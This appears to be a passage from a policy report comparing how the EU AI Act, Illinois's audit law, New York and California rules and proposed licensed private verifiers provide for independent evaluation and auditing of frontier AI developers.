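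The code's drafters had considered a larger role for the government. The Decoder quoted a first draft that called for independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators." *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, proposed that the code encourage outside assessment only if a model added risk, its developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. The final code contains versions of the first and third conditions but omits the second, so a developer with an excellent internal team still needs an outside assessor. The similarity doesn't show that the submission influenced the text.

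### The European Commission's own inspections

Under the AI Act, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model without relying on evaluators that the developer chooses. It can do this if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It must give reasons and a deadline when it demands access.

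The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on August 10, 2026. Under its rules, the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests and learn what the inspectors are looking for.

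No evaluator working by agreement has an enforceable right to this much. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a developer with $60 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.8 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily before opening formal proceedings.

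The Commission can do the work itself or appoint outside experts. It can find them through an open call, through public procurement or on its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources when judging independence, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) called a similar test in the March draft weaker than those for medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency, for example, bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years.

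Uuk also recognized that strict rules could leave too few candidates, and proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028. This is a sensible compromise in a field of a few hundred people, provided that someone else checks the work of those who make the move. The final rules require experts to declare their interests and let the Commission dismiss any expert whose independence is in serious doubt, both of which Uuk had requested. They do not include Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on joining a developer after an inspection.

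Uuk also asked that the Commission publish its findings, but the rules do not require this either, and the Commission's experts must keep sensitive information confidential. The public could therefore learn less from an inspection with full access to the weights than from METR's six days at OpenAI.

The Commission's power also has gaps. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Article 92 might therefore not cover an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, though it would lose customers there.

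*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, far fewer than the UK AI Security Institute. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI.

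So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Some of the requests covered independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received them. If their answers are inadequate, it can carry out an inspection, but it does not appear to have announced one yet.

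### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as broadly similar to California's and New York's except for the audit requirement.

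The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. For example, if Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in Goodfire in 2025, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and show that it is competent to do the audit.

The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client or how many years the two can work together, and it doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the client consulting services. Gujarat's old rules limited how many clients an auditor could have and how many years it could audit each plant, but false readings were still common. Illinois's test would rule out an investor acting as an auditor, but it wouldn't prevent an auditor from being lenient with a client to keep the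 contract.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on site and by restricting copying and note-taking. Strict limits on note-taking may make it hard for the auditor to support a critical finding.

Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it measures and manages catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has done this and whether its internal controls work. For example, if the framework calls for a certain biology test, the auditor can ask whether the developer ran it. But the auditor doesn't have to test the model or decide whether the developer set its danger threshold too high.

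The part of the Act that the auditor checks also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. So an auditor could arguably examine whether the evidence supports a developer's claim that its model is safe, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, though the Act probably requires much less.

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that too. The EU's AI Office receives developers' own reports without these redactions, so Illinois has a stronger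 rule than the EU on audits but a weaker one on what the regulator sees.

A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit could cost more than the first fine, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The embarrassment of openly breaking the law would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would.

Illinois requires the framework to address risks from models that a company uses only internally, which the Commission's inspectors might not reach. Developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. The Act also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors or evaluators among the people they can tell. An employee in the position of the three researchers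 OpenAI dismissed in October would need some other protection for talking to METR.

Large developers will share the state's cost of running the system through a small levy, which pays for the overseer but not the auditors. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits need. Just over a year of that time remains.

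### New York, California and the federal government

Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

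SB 53 also makes large developers publish how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer can truthfully report that none did. Publication still helps outsiders a little, because they can compare a company's public framework with what it later does. But a researcher who finds a broken promise can't sue for the penalty. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's law, and the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits.

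The federal government could still override all three laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, which suggests the order had not stopped the state's preparations.

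Illinois lets a developer meet the state's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. Congress could still pass a weaker law that explicitly replaces the state's.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license private bodies that would check AI developers. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued for this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the safety goals and would license and oversee private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of meeting those goals. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

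The main attraction of private verifiers is speed. They can change their tests without waiting for a new law, which matters when models change every few months. They can also pay higher salaries than a government agency, and competition could reward a verifier that finds a cheaper or more accurate test.

California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have made this kind of checking voluntary. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification because they could have used it as a defense in court if a certified model later injured someone or damaged property.

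The obvious danger is that developers would shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose there are five licensed bodies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a certain unsafe model. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all five has about a 41% chance of getting a certificate:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Nobody in this example is corrupt, and each verifier is right nine times out of ten. If verifiers also knew that a reputation for strictness would lose them customers, a bad certificate would be more likely. Under SB 813, that certificate could do further damage by weakening an injured person's lawsuit.

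The state could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but only if it could recognize leniency, which would require it to repeat some of the tests or wait for an accident. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they had approached would help more, and assigning verifiers at random would remove the developers' choice altogether.

Developers can also shop for a lenient auditor when auditors don't need a license. Illinois lets a developer hire any auditor that meets the Act's general standards, and the Act doesn't require the developer to disclose which candidates it rejected. A license that the state could revoke would be an improvement, provided it didn't come with protection from lawsuits.

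### What small research groups gain

A small academic team that wants to test a new model, such as a professor and two students, gains the most from a part of the EU code that applies after release. Developers that sign the code must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to its raw reasoning, if available. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer free credits for their public models, but these would cover only part of what the code requires.

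The developer must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. Evaluators must avoid endangering the public, misusing people's data or making threats, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (six weeks). OpenAI's policy aims for 90 days. The code's terms come close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and add better access.

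Under the code, an outside researcher can apply to evaluate a model but has no right to be accepted. The developer decides how many evaluators are adequate and can set stricter criteria for those who test the version with fewer safeguards. It does not have to accept any outside evaluators for a model it judges similarly safe. A research group that depends on the developer's funding would not count as independent.

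If the developer issues a public call for evaluators before release, the professor could respond. The professor could also apply to become one of the Commission's experts, but would then investigate the Commission's questions under its confidentiality rules. In Illinois, an auditor could hire the group for a narrow task. California's SB 53 offers researchers only the possibility of computing time on CalCompute.

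A developer that has signed the code can therefore still turn the professor away, and the code provides no appeal. If the developer seems to be ignoring its own published criteria, the professor can report it through the AI Office's complaint tool. The AI Office could then question the developer, but the code gives it no explicit power to overrule the developer and choose the professor.
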